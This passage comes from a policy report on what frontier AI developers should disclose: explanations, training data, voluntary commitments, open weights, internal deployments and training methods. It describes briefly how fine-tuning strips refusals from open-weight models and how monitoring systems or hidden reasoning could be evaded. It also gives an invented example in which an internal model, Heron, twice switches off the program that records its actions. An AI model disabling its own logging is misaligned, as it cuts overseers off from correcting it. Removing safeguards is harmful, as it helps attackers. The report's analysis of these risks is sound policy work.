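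These teachers lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in the rules, adjust their behaviour to them and contest mistakes. She argues that people's interest in this ability grounds a right to explanation because the interest is weighty, explanations protect it better than the alternatives, and providing them does not burden decision-makers too much. The last condition matters most for trade secrets. Vredenburgh asks for the general rules, the reasons for them and free expert help in using them, but not for an algorithm's code or a full history of each decision.

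The Australian welfare scandal known as Robodebt, which both philosophers discuss, shows that knowing a system's general rule can be enough to contest its decisions. The government's system averaged a person's annual income across every fortnight of the year and demanded money back if the average was too high for the benefits they had received. Suppose a seasonal worker earned $26,000 in half a year and claimed benefits during the other half, when she earned nothing. The system would treat her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no income, and send her a debt notice. A one-sentence explanation of the averaging would let her see the mistake and contest it without seeing any code.

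#### Can customers simply leave?

A company can answer that governments rule people whether or not they agree to it, while its customers chose to sign up. Customers who dislike a chatbot's rules or the company's secrecy can cancel.

Lazar replies that your consent cannot bind other people, even though the data you hand over may let a company draw conclusions about them. Lazar also argues that consent means little without a reasonable alternative, and that dropping out of digital life altogether is too burdensome to count as one. Vredenburgh similarly treats a private institution as non-voluntary if it distributes goods that people cannot reasonably do without, such as work or credit.

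These replies are stronger in some cases than in others. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's refusals can switch to Claude or run an open-weight model at home much more easily than a benefits claimant can find another welfare office. As long as that is true, ordinary customers have a fairly weak claim to information on this ground. A job applicant has a far stronger claim if the employer uses an AI model to sort applications, because she never agreed to anything and may be screened by the same model at the next employer. The employer owes her the rule used to sort applications and the reasons for it, and the developer owes the employer whatever information it needs to answer her honestly. The wider public's claim grows as more decisions come to depend on a few companies' models, whoever the formal customer is.

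Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. That is sensible when someone can check the outcomes. Lazar accepts that a patient may reasonably prefer a drug that works for unknown reasons to a worse one that doctors understand, because trials can test the drug and the doctor wants the patient to recover. But if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that he will offend again, nobody will ever know what he would have done if released, so people have to examine the procedure instead. Lazar insists that this does not require a technical explanation of the model's inner workings.

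Under the argument from power, then, a developer should disclose the rules it wants its models to follow, who set them and how it enforces them. This argument requires more disclosure about training than the argument from risk, because Lazar also wants explanations to reveal the training data, so that people can judge whether it is a proper basis for a decision. He allows for secrecy by letting the explanation go to a different audience. An army cannot explain its use of AI to the enemy, but it can explain it in a secure room to the elected representatives who oversee it.

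### The public's writing

Developers could not have made their models without a vast amount of text that other people wrote. This suggests another argument:

1. Anyone who builds something valuable largely out of other people's work, without asking them, owes them something in return.
2. Frontier developers have built valuable models largely out of the public's writing, mostly without asking.
3. Therefore they owe the public something in return.

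Williams (2026) makes the case in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* by comparing AI companies to the English landowners who, between about 1600 and 1800, fenced off land on which villagers had been entitled to graze animals and collect firewood. He thinks the companies are doing something similar to the shared store of human knowledge. He cites an estimate by Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel that the training text would be the largest cost of a major model if developers had to pay for it. The companies hope for revenues in the trillions, but he estimates that the people who wrote the text can so far expect a few billion at most, mostly from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over their books.

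Williams goes too far in inferring that the text is responsible for most of a model's value and that the work done inside companies like OpenAI is incidental by comparison. A fairer conclusion is that both are necessary. The cost of replacing the text doesn't show how much of the model's value comes from it. As Williams himself says, developers draw on the same public collections, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. If the text accounted for nearly all of a model's value, anyone with a copy and enough computers could match the best models.

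#### Tomato juice in the sea

The American philosopher Robert Nozick found a weak point in Locke's theory that people come to own a thing by mixing their labour with it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea so that its molecules spread evenly through the water, and asked whether he would then own the sea or would have just wasted his juice. Mancilla uses the example in *A Can of Tomato Juice in the Sea* to question the ownership claims of people who breed genetically modified organisms, since a breeder adds a little to a great deal that he did not make.

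The example counts against some arguments developers might make. A company does not come to own the world's writing by adding its own work to it, and the public keeps its claims on that writing. The example counts equally against an individual author who claims to own a model because it contains some trace of her essay, which was one of many millions that went into it.

The comparison also fails in two ways. A developer adds much more than a can of juice, given what a frontier training run costs. And everyone can still read the essay after a company has trained a model on it, whereas villagers could no longer graze their cows on fenced land.

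#### What kind of debt it is

Developers might say that they owe nothing, because novelists also learn from other people's novels, legally and without paying for what they learn. Williams replies that only AI lets companies exploit the common stock on an industrial scale, and that the millions of people who contributed to it had no chance to consent. He adds that machine-made text is now clogging systems, such as peer review, that filter out bad work. If he is right about the damage, the comparison with novelists fails, because developers are leaving the contributors worse off. He also seems right that something can be legal and still unjust.

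Payment is the most natural way to settle a debt for materials. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would gather training data from the internet and license it to developers for a percentage of their revenue. A trust is more practical than individual payments, which would be tiny. Even $1.5 billion, divided among a billion people who have written something online, would come to $1.50 each. But licensing would put some developers at a competitive disadvantage. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) points out that companies in countries with looser copyright rules could go on using far more text than those that had to get permission.

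Developers could also give the public something other than money in return. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) compares AI models to public libraries and argues that everyone should have access to the models' output, whether or not they can pay. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) proposes a combination of measures, including standard disclosures about datasets and models, contributions of good data to the public, and forms of shared ownership.

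The public's contribution to a model is a weaker reason for disclosure than for payment or access. A farmer who sells wheat to a baker can expect to be paid, but not to be given the recipe. Likewise, the public has no obvious claim to safety tests or training code. Writers whose work may have been used without permission are an exception, because they need to know whether a developer used it before they can ask for payment or object. The argument therefore supports disclosing the sources of training data, but does little to support disclosing anything else.

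### Promises

People ought to keep their promises, and frontier developers have publicly promised to disclose certain things. This is the simplest of the four arguments. It requires no assumptions about risk or power, but it depends on what the companies actually said.

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows technology policy, summarises their main promise on disclosure as publishing a report on every significant new model they released to the public, covering the model's abilities, limits, appropriate uses and risks to society. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies also promise to have their own staff and independent experts test major new models for dangers before public release.

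The companies promised only limited openness. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), they agreed in the same document to treat model weights as core intellectual property. They would protect the weights but report on what the model could do, much as a chemical plant protects its process but reports its emissions. The commitments apply only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others on the market at the time, according to the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. The promise to publish reports does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Fortune (2023) also pointed out that the commitments mentioned third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold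 the companies to account.

The companies' promises to publish safety reports showed their weaknesses in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all. Transformer reported a defence of Google's conduct, that the companies had never promised to publish the report on the same day as the model. That may be true of the wording, but for several weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and the promise was presumably meant to let them find out.

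Sixteen companies then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024 in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. The signatories promised to assess risks before and during training and at release, and to be publicly transparent about how they did so. The exceptions, which Belfield (2025) quotes in full in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, let a company withhold information if publishing it would "increase risk" or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company should still give more detail to "trusted actors" such as its home government, "as appropriate".

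Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* calls the promise limited for this reason. The exceptions are reasonable in principle, and Lazar's argument about the army would support very similar ones. But the company itself weighs its commercial loss against the benefit to society, and outsiders cannot check the result without seeing what it withheld. The promise still has some force, because commercial sensitivity excuses silence only when the loss is disproportionate to the public benefit. A company with a good reason for not telling the public may also still have to tell its government.

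These promises create a duty even though they are vague and voluntary. People make most promises voluntarily, and they must keep even a vague promise, though its vagueness affects how much they have promised. A more serious problem than vagueness is that developers that promised nothing would owe nothing, so the argument is hardest on those that were willing to commit. Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic gave this as a reason for putting disclosure into law, and proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its own safety framework. Some AI statutes have since done this.

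### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

The case for disclosure would be weaker if disclosure didn't change how companies behave. Transformer argues that transparency lets outside experts catch mistakes, and suggests that they might have noticed the fault that made a GPT-4o update excessively flattering, which OpenAI's own tests missed. That is plausible but hypothetical. Pollution control provides a longer record of how companies respond to disclosure.

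The 1986 law that followed Bhopal created the Toxics Release Inventory, an annual public list of the toxic chemicals that American factories release. Factories with at least ten employees that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report how much they release into the air, water and ground. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each site. This part of the law sets no limit on the releases.

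In 1988, as the first reports came due, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies that reported emissions lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen showed in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the reporting list fell by nearly half between 1988 and the late 1990s.

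It is less clear how much of this fall was real and how much came from disclosure. Factories usually estimate their releases and can change how they do it. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with government air monitors in 2006 and found that large reported drops in some chemicals, including lead, did not always show up in the air. A factory that falls just below the reporting threshold also disappears from the total, even though it still pollutes. In 2008, Lori Bennear used Massachusetts data to show that this could account for a substantial part of the apparent decline.

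The headline figure almost certainly overstates the inventory's effect. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the agency ran a separate programme that asked companies to reduce 17 of the chemicals voluntarily. There were no comparable national figures from before the law, so nobody can say how fast releases were already falling. The inventory probably did reduce pollution, though, since the link between share prices and later reductions is hard to explain otherwise.

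In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared the inventory with other disclosure schemes to learn why some work and others fail. They found that information changes conduct when it becomes part of decisions that people already make. Readers have to care about the information, receive it when they are choosing, understand it easily and have an alternative. The company then has to notice how readers respond and be able to improve.

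Restaurant grades in Los Angeles meet these conditions well. Since 1998 restaurants have had to display a letter grade from the county's health inspectors. Diners see it at the door and can eat elsewhere, and owners who lose customers know they can improve the grade by cleaning the kitchen. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the American government introduced in 2002 failed because they warned people of danger without explaining how to respond.

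A system card fits this pattern for a business choosing between two models, but not for someone who might die in an epidemic that a model helped cause. She buys nothing from the developer, so she can't take her business elsewhere. Disclosure can protect her only if the information reaches someone who can act on her behalf, such as an official, an investor or a journalist.

*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, lists ten limits of transparency, several of which apply here. Disclosure may only make people cynical if nobody has the power to respond to it. It can expose the people it was supposed to protect. A company can also bury the important facts under a mass of others. Ananny and Crawford worry most that people may see inside a system without understanding it, particularly if the system keeps changing. Their criticism does not favour secrecy, because people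 without information are no better able to hold a company to account.

### The disclosure test

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about anything a developer keeps secret. The list is original to this report, and no law or company has adopted it.

1. Does the item bear on a risk that other people run, or on power that others hold over them?
2. Can those people learn it in some other way?
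3. What harm would release do?
4. Who is the smallest audience that would be sufficient?

The arguments from risk and power suggest asking first whether a secret concerns a danger to other people or power over them. By this test, a factory should disclose a gas leak but can normally keep its catalyst secret. If the answer is no, the presumption in favour of secrecy normally stands, except where the company has a debt to someone or has made a promise. Writers may need to know whether a developer used their work even if no danger follows from it, and a company that has promised a report owes the report.

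Vredenburgh requires that a burden on decision-makers should be necessary, so it matters whether people can learn the information elsewhere. If outsiders can discover a model's weakness by using the model, the developer has less need to describe it. When a model never leaves the company, the company is usually the only source of that information.

Whether a company can fairly object to a disclosure depends partly on how the disclosure would harm it. Ginger has a fair complaint if Fred publishes her recipe and rivals copy it, but not if she loses customers because they learn about the peanuts. Similarly, a developer can object to a disclosure that would let a competitor reproduce its model. Its objection is much weaker if it fears only that buyers would learn of a fault or that authors would learn they have a good claim against it.

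The examples of the doctor who needs to know what a patient has breathed and of Lazar's secure room raise the last question, which is who should receive the information. An audience is sufficient if it can understand the information and act on it. Belfield gives the example of a developer's defences against theft of its model. The theft of a dangerous model would endanger people who cannot inspect those defences themselves, but a full public description would help the thieves. Belfield therefore suggests that the developer state publicly whether its security meets its commitments and give its government the details, including where it stands on a five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND.

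Training dates are a harder case. Belfield points out that advance notice of a powerful model would help schools, job centres, evaluators and the police to prepare, but would also tell competitors when to expect it. A confidential notice to the government would protect the company's plans and would be enough for evaluators and the police, but not for thousands of schools, which could not all be told without in effect telling competitors too. Belfield leaves others to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. The four questions do not settle the matter either, but they clarify that the disagreement is about whether giving schools a few months to prepare matters more than letting a company keep its plans from competitors.

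## Model weights, and models kept inside the company

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone a working copy. People mostly learn about a danger from test results and incident reports, whereas releasing the weights of a dangerous model can add to the danger. The first question of the disclosure test is easy to answer, since a powerful model plainly bears on risks to other people. The harder questions are whether the public can learn what it needs without the weights, how much harm their release would do, and who needs a copy.

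### The case for releasing weights

Some research is possible only with the weights. A customer of a closed model sees only its inputs and outputs, while a researcher with the weights can also record the calculations in between, change some of the numbers and see how the answers change. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count this among the main benefits of open weights. Researchers can also attack an open-weight model with the same tools a criminal would have, which makes their tests more realistic. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models.

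Open weights also prevent a single company from deciding who may use a model, for what, and at what price. This is a major theme of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, which argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in very few hands. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the letter's signatories by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

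People who have downloaded a model can keep using it after the developer withdraws it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, mentions this reliability as a benefit in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For example, a hospital that spent a year checking a model against its own records could keep using that exact version without having to send patient data outside the building.

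The letter also argues that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The episode shows that an open model can help a defender, but not whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

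Most of these benefits do not require any particular developer to publish its weights. The hospital needs a good open-weight model, but it matters little which company made it. The letter asks governments not to restrict open weights prematurely, but it doesn't claim that companies have a duty to release them. OpenAI and Google could therefore sign it and still keep their best models closed. If every developer left the job to others, there would be no good open models. That is a reason for governments to support them, and the letter proposes public investment in shared datasets and wider access to computing power.

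Independent study is the exception, because researchers learn very little about Claude from testing GLM-5.2. Each developer is therefore responsible for whether outsiders can study its own models.

### The case against

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them once others have copied them. The July letter concedes this and adds that modified versions are difficult to trace. The developer of a closed model can also fix a fault for everyone at once, whereas a fix to a model with public weights reaches only those who install it.

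Open-weight models can refuse dangerous requests because their developers train them to, but this training is easy to undo. An attacker collects a small number of harmful requests with helpful answers, trains the model briefly on them, and gets a version that no longer refuses. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the safeguarded model itself would produce these examples, so attackers did not need to write them. One skilled team can pass its altered model to people who could not have made it. Even harmless extra training, such as adapting a model to a company's business, can weaken the safeguards by accident.

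Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, without much success. Researchers defeated leading methods by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works considerably better, although a user can still paste the missing information into a request. A newer idea is to confine dangerous abilities to separate modules that the developer removes before release, but so far researchers have demonstrated it only in small models.

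Anthropic replied to the letter three days later with a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he worries most about biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while protecting a population against it takes years even if everything goes well. He wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models to settle such questions before release. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

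Theft carries most of the dangers of release, since a thief can strip out the safeguards, but it has few of the benefits because researchers and defenders don't get the weights. The risk is real. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The July letter cites the possibility of a breach as a reason not to rely only on closed models. That is a fair warning, but the remedy is better security, since publishing the weights would also make them available to anyone who might have stolen them.

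### What a file of weights tells the public

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. TechInformed reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, more than most laptops can store.

Nobody can learn much by reading a model's weights, so people have to run the model, which takes powerful computers and some skill. Tse and colleagues think this limits misuse of the largest models mainly to well-resourced groups, because only they can run and retrain them. Running large models is getting easier, and Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, but retraining a model of that size takes much more equipment. The equipment and skill required also keep most citizens from examining the model themselves.

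Researchers with the skill and computers to study a model's weights still can't always explain its behavior. If a model gives poor legal advice in Polish, for example, the developer may have used few Polish legal texts, or later training may have damaged what the model had learned from them. Researchers can rarely tell which from the weights alone, and they can't repeat the training without more information. The weights also don't include the results of the developer's own safety tests or a record of any incidents involving the model.

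The public benefits from published weights mostly through a fairly small number of specialists who study the model and report what they find. If those specialists could do the same work without a public release, giving access to them alone might be enough.

### Access without release

Under structured access, a developer lets selected people use or study a model on set conditions but keeps the weights. The simplest arrangement is to let approved users send requests to a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

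A research interface allows closer study. For example, a researcher could write an experiment that records a model's internal values when it gives a false answer despite having the information to recognise it as false. The developer would run the experiment on its own computers and send her the measurements without the weights. A developer could also let researchers study a model under supervision. Some national statistics offices do this with confidential tax records, which economists analyse in a secure room, and staff check the results before the economists take them away.

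Structured access can replace public release for much of the research that needs a model's internals, but it can't fully replace the independence of owning a copy. The developer decides who gets access, which experiments it will run and when access ends, and a researcher whose results embarrass the developer may worry about not being invited back. Structured access also doesn't help a hospital that wants to keep using an old version or a customer who wants a cheaper supplier. Other companies' open-weight models can meet those needs, though, which makes this limitation less serious.

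A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues recommend restricted or staged release for models in their "yellow zone", where the risk is tolerable only with safeguards. They recommend releasing green-zone models in full and suspending the release of red-zone ones.

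Staging a release gives defenders a head start, but the last step is as irreversible as any other release. The research organisation Epoch AI later tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a web browser whose programmers publish code repairs before users receive them. Anyone who understands a repair can work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers can send out updates faster, but nobody can withdraw the model.

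### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Supporters of open weights point out that a release adds danger only if it gives people something they did not already have. This added danger is called marginal risk. For example, if 50 criminal groups can already carry out a certain attack, and 60 could with a new open-weight model, the marginal risk comes from the 10 additional groups.

The result depends on what counts as already available. A closed model may be as capable as the new open one but refuse to help with the attack, so criminals do not really have its abilities. The first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level can therefore add a great deal of risk even if closed models reached that level months earlier, while the second adds much less. Small steps can also add up to a large one, so Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the total change from time to time as well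 as comparing each model with the last.

Researchers usually measure how many months open models trail closed ones by comparing an open model's release date with that of the closed model it has just matched. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, and the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, in a 32-step exercise that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises, and the simulated company had no staff defending it.

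Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January, as measured by an index that combines many tests of general ability. That gap equals 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| What was measured | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
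| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | about 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that open models are catching up at hacking, but Epoch AI's more recent estimate of the gap is near the top of AISI's latest range. The two organisations use different tests, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing.

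A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, on 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The leading American models scored 76.2% on average and took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and never took full control. On the simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, although it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

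The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, while Kimi K3 helped with the attacks without resistance. A criminal may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

The Decoder suggests that safeguards may also explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other things. American officials accuse Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Because Fable refuses advanced hacking requests, its answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about hacking. The evidence fits the accusation but does not prove it. If the explanation is right, keeping weights secret does not stop a model's abilities from spreading, but refusing dangerous requests slows the spread of the most dangerous abilities.

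Keeping the weights of the best models closed therefore delays the spread of their abilities by perhaps half a year, if the recent pattern holds. The value of that delay depends on how people use it. Software companies with access to the best closed models can use the time to find and repair flaws. In biology, where Amodei expects defences to take years, half a year would help much less. AISI warns against drawing any conclusion about other abilities from its hacking results. Those results are also no basis for predicting how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

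The gap between closed and open models also supports different decisions for different models. If a frontier developer published its strongest model today, it would give everyone abilities that open models might not reach for months, and defenders would lose that time to prepare. The misuse argument for secrecy is much weaker for an old closed model that open models already match in every dangerous field. The company could still keep that model closed as its own property, but could no longer plausibly cite public safety as the main reason.

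Under the disclosure test, then, a frontier developer has no general duty to publish the weights of its best model. The public needs to know what the model can do and how it fails, and researchers with good access can find out and report much of this. The developer owes them that access because its secrecy prevents them from studying the model in any other way.

All these measurements compare open models with closed ones whose abilities outsiders can test. Epoch AI's table, for example, includes an unreleased Google system called AI Co-Mathematician but gives it no score. If a model spends three months inside a company and open models match it four months after its release, the world has seven months to prepare. AI Frontiers calls the months before release an "adaptation buffer" and suggests that security firms could use the new model during that time to repair flaws. They can do this only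 if the developer tells them the model exists and lets them use it.

### Models that outsiders cannot query

Outsiders who doubt a claim about a model the company sells can at least prompt the model themselves, but they cannot do this with a model kept inside the company.

A model kept inside the company can still affect the public. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, worry most about models that help to build other models. A faulty or sabotaged one could distort safety research, leave weaknesses in code or corrupt the data used to train its successor, which the company may then sell to millions of people. AI Frontiers compares developers to laboratories that handle dangerous germs, since governments regulate even those that sell nothing to the public.

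Charnock and colleagues list fifteen questions, in four categories, for developers to answer. The questions cover any model that does important work on AI research, training or the company's own systems, even if customers can also use it. This is sensible, because a public model may have far more freedom inside the company than outside it.

**Capabilities.** The developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and whether they are much better at anything dangerous, such as hacking. It would also give the internal models' scores on a few public tests and the share of its computing power used to run these models. Outsiders could then see how fast AI is advancing inside the company. But rivals could also learn about a new model long before its release, and they might hurry if they learned that the company had moved much of its computing power to internal research. Charnock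 and colleagues therefore suggest giving the public rounded figures or a delayed account, and showing regulators the rest. Anthropic has already published one such summary figure, a fourfold average gain in productivity that its staff reported from using Mythos Preview.

**Usage.** Outsiders would learn what work the models do, how long they run without human direction, and how much of their training work people review. A model that suggests code for an engineer to read is less worrying than one that rewrites training code overnight and applies the changes itself. Disclosure could reveal clever methods for rivals to copy. Developers may also fear criticism if they admit to little supervision, but the people who would bear the consequences have good reason to criticise. Giving the public a general description and trusted outsiders the details would protect developers' methods without hiding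 any lack of supervision.

**Safety mitigations** are the measures that prevent or catch bad behaviour by the model. The developer would describe them, explain how hard it had tried to defeat them, and give the model's scores on tests for such behaviour. This can reassure outsiders and let experts spot weaknesses. But full details of a monitoring system could help an intruder, and perhaps the monitored models themselves, evade it. Charnock and colleagues point out that methods for training a model to behave well are usually safer to describe than the system that monitors it for violations.

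Questions about governance cover what staff may not do with the model, who has access to it, which behaviour would raise an alarm and what would happen next. The answers could reveal that a handful of people control a very powerful system, which matters even if the model works perfectly. They also let readers judge a company's precautions. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's behaviour before giving it to staff widely, so readers can consider whether that was enough. Charnock and colleagues concede that a duty to publish may discourage a company from looking closely at its own practices, since it would have to report any faults it found. A company might also use a rival's weaker rules to excuse its own.

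Charnock and colleagues would start with four answers if fifteen are too many. They say a developer should disclose which worrying behaviour it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safeguards it has, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the developer's use of its internal models changes significantly.

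An outsider would have trouble checking any of this. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written claim could count against them if it later proved false. But someone has to discover that the claim is false, which is least likely when the model is kept inside the company. These reports are much more useful if outside evaluators can also examine the models.

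### An invented example

Suppose a developer called Northgate has a model, Heron, that it does not plan to sell. Its engineers use Heron to revise the code that trains the company's next public model. Heron often works for six hours without direction, and people review 40% of its changes. It finds serious software flaws three times as often as Northgate's public model does. It has twice switched off a program that records its actions, apparently because the program was slowing it down.

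Heron passes the first question of the disclosure test. A thief could use it to attack other companies, and its mistakes could end up in a product that millions of people use. People outside Northgate cannot query Heron, so they can learn about these risks only if Northgate discloses them. The harm that disclosure would cause and the smallest audience that would be sufficient differ from one item to the next.

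| Item | Harm that disclosure could do | Smallest sufficient audience |
|---|---|---|
| Heron is far better than the public model at finding flaws | Rivals and thieves learn that it is valuable | The public for the general fact, government security officials for the test results |
| People review 40% of its changes | Criticism of Northgate | The public |
| It twice switched off the recording program | Details could help someone else do the same | A regulator immediately, the public in summary after the repair |
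| How Northgate monitors Heron | An intruder could evade the monitoring | Outside evaluators |
| The share of computing that Heron uses | Rivals learn Northgate's plans | A regulator |
| Heron's weights | Irreversible spread of its hacking ability | Nobody outside, though evaluators can test it on Northgate's computers |

Northgate might object to the first row because officials can warn software companies without telling everyone else. This is its best objection, since most people cannot repair software. But voters also have to decide whether the rules for companies like Northgate are strict enough, and they cannot do that sensibly if they think the public model is the best one in existence. A general statement would be enough for that and would give a thief little practical help.

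Whether 40% is enough depends on which changes engineers review. It may be plenty if they review every change to the safety training and skip routine changes to file names, but it could be alarming if they just read the shortest changes. Charnock and colleagues ask only for the proportion and the reviewing methods, but Northgate should also say how it chooses what to review.

Northgate would owe much less if Heron only summarised meetings and had no special abilities. The duty depends on what a model can do and what the company lets it do, and either can change quickly. Northgate could file a report on Monday, give Heron control of the training code on Tuesday, and finish training its next model before another report was due 90 days later. The rule about significant changes is meant to cover this, but Northgate itself would decide whether Tuesday's change was significant.

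## Training methods and data

Stealing a model's weights requires copying a file that may run to terabytes, but an employee can take an algorithmic secret just by remembering it. If an engineer learns that leaving mathematics texts until the end of training halves its cost, a rival that hires her can use the finding for every model it trains from then on.

Training methods may be valuable property, which is a good reason to keep them secret. But they may also be evidence of a risk, because the way a developer trains a model can affect whether anyone can tell what the model is doing. AI differs somewhat in this respect from a chemical plant, whose neighbours can protect themselves without knowing how it makes its products.

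### Astra's hidden reasoning

In the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an unannounced technique had contributed to the model's performance. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identifies it as "recurrent depth". An ordinary Transformer runs through its stack of layers once for each token. A model with recurrent depth repeats some of those layers several times, so it does more computation before producing any text. This can make a model considerably cheaper to run, but part of its reasoning no longer appears in words.

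Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Peter Wildeford, by then at the AI Policy Network, told Kahn that this was one of the few ways investigators had been able to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of the technique in Astra to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki also promised to give more details of the design later. Several experts were less worried about Astra than about other developers copying the technique and taking it further.

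Pachocki had helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a warning on this subject which recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper also recommended that developers evaluate and report this, and that the EU's code of practice calls for them to report it to the EU's AI Office.

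OpenAI could have told the public what it needed to know about Astra without publishing the details a rival would want, such as which layers to repeat, how often, and how to keep training stable. Outsiders assessing Astra need to know that some of its reasoning happens without text and how much this weakens monitoring. Astra's system card did report that its written reasoning was a poorer guide than its predecessor's. But people who wanted to discourage other developers from using the technique also needed to know what it was, at least by name.

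The problem is not limited to this technique. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) presents evidence that pretraining, model design and reward training all affect how well people can monitor a model's reasoning.

### A method that passed peer review

Some developers publish much more. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. The journal *Nature* published a revised version of the paper on 17 September 2025, after eight reviewers had examined it. R1 was probably the first widely used language model to go through peer review.

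The core of the method is short. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one. The training program then compares each score with the others in the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

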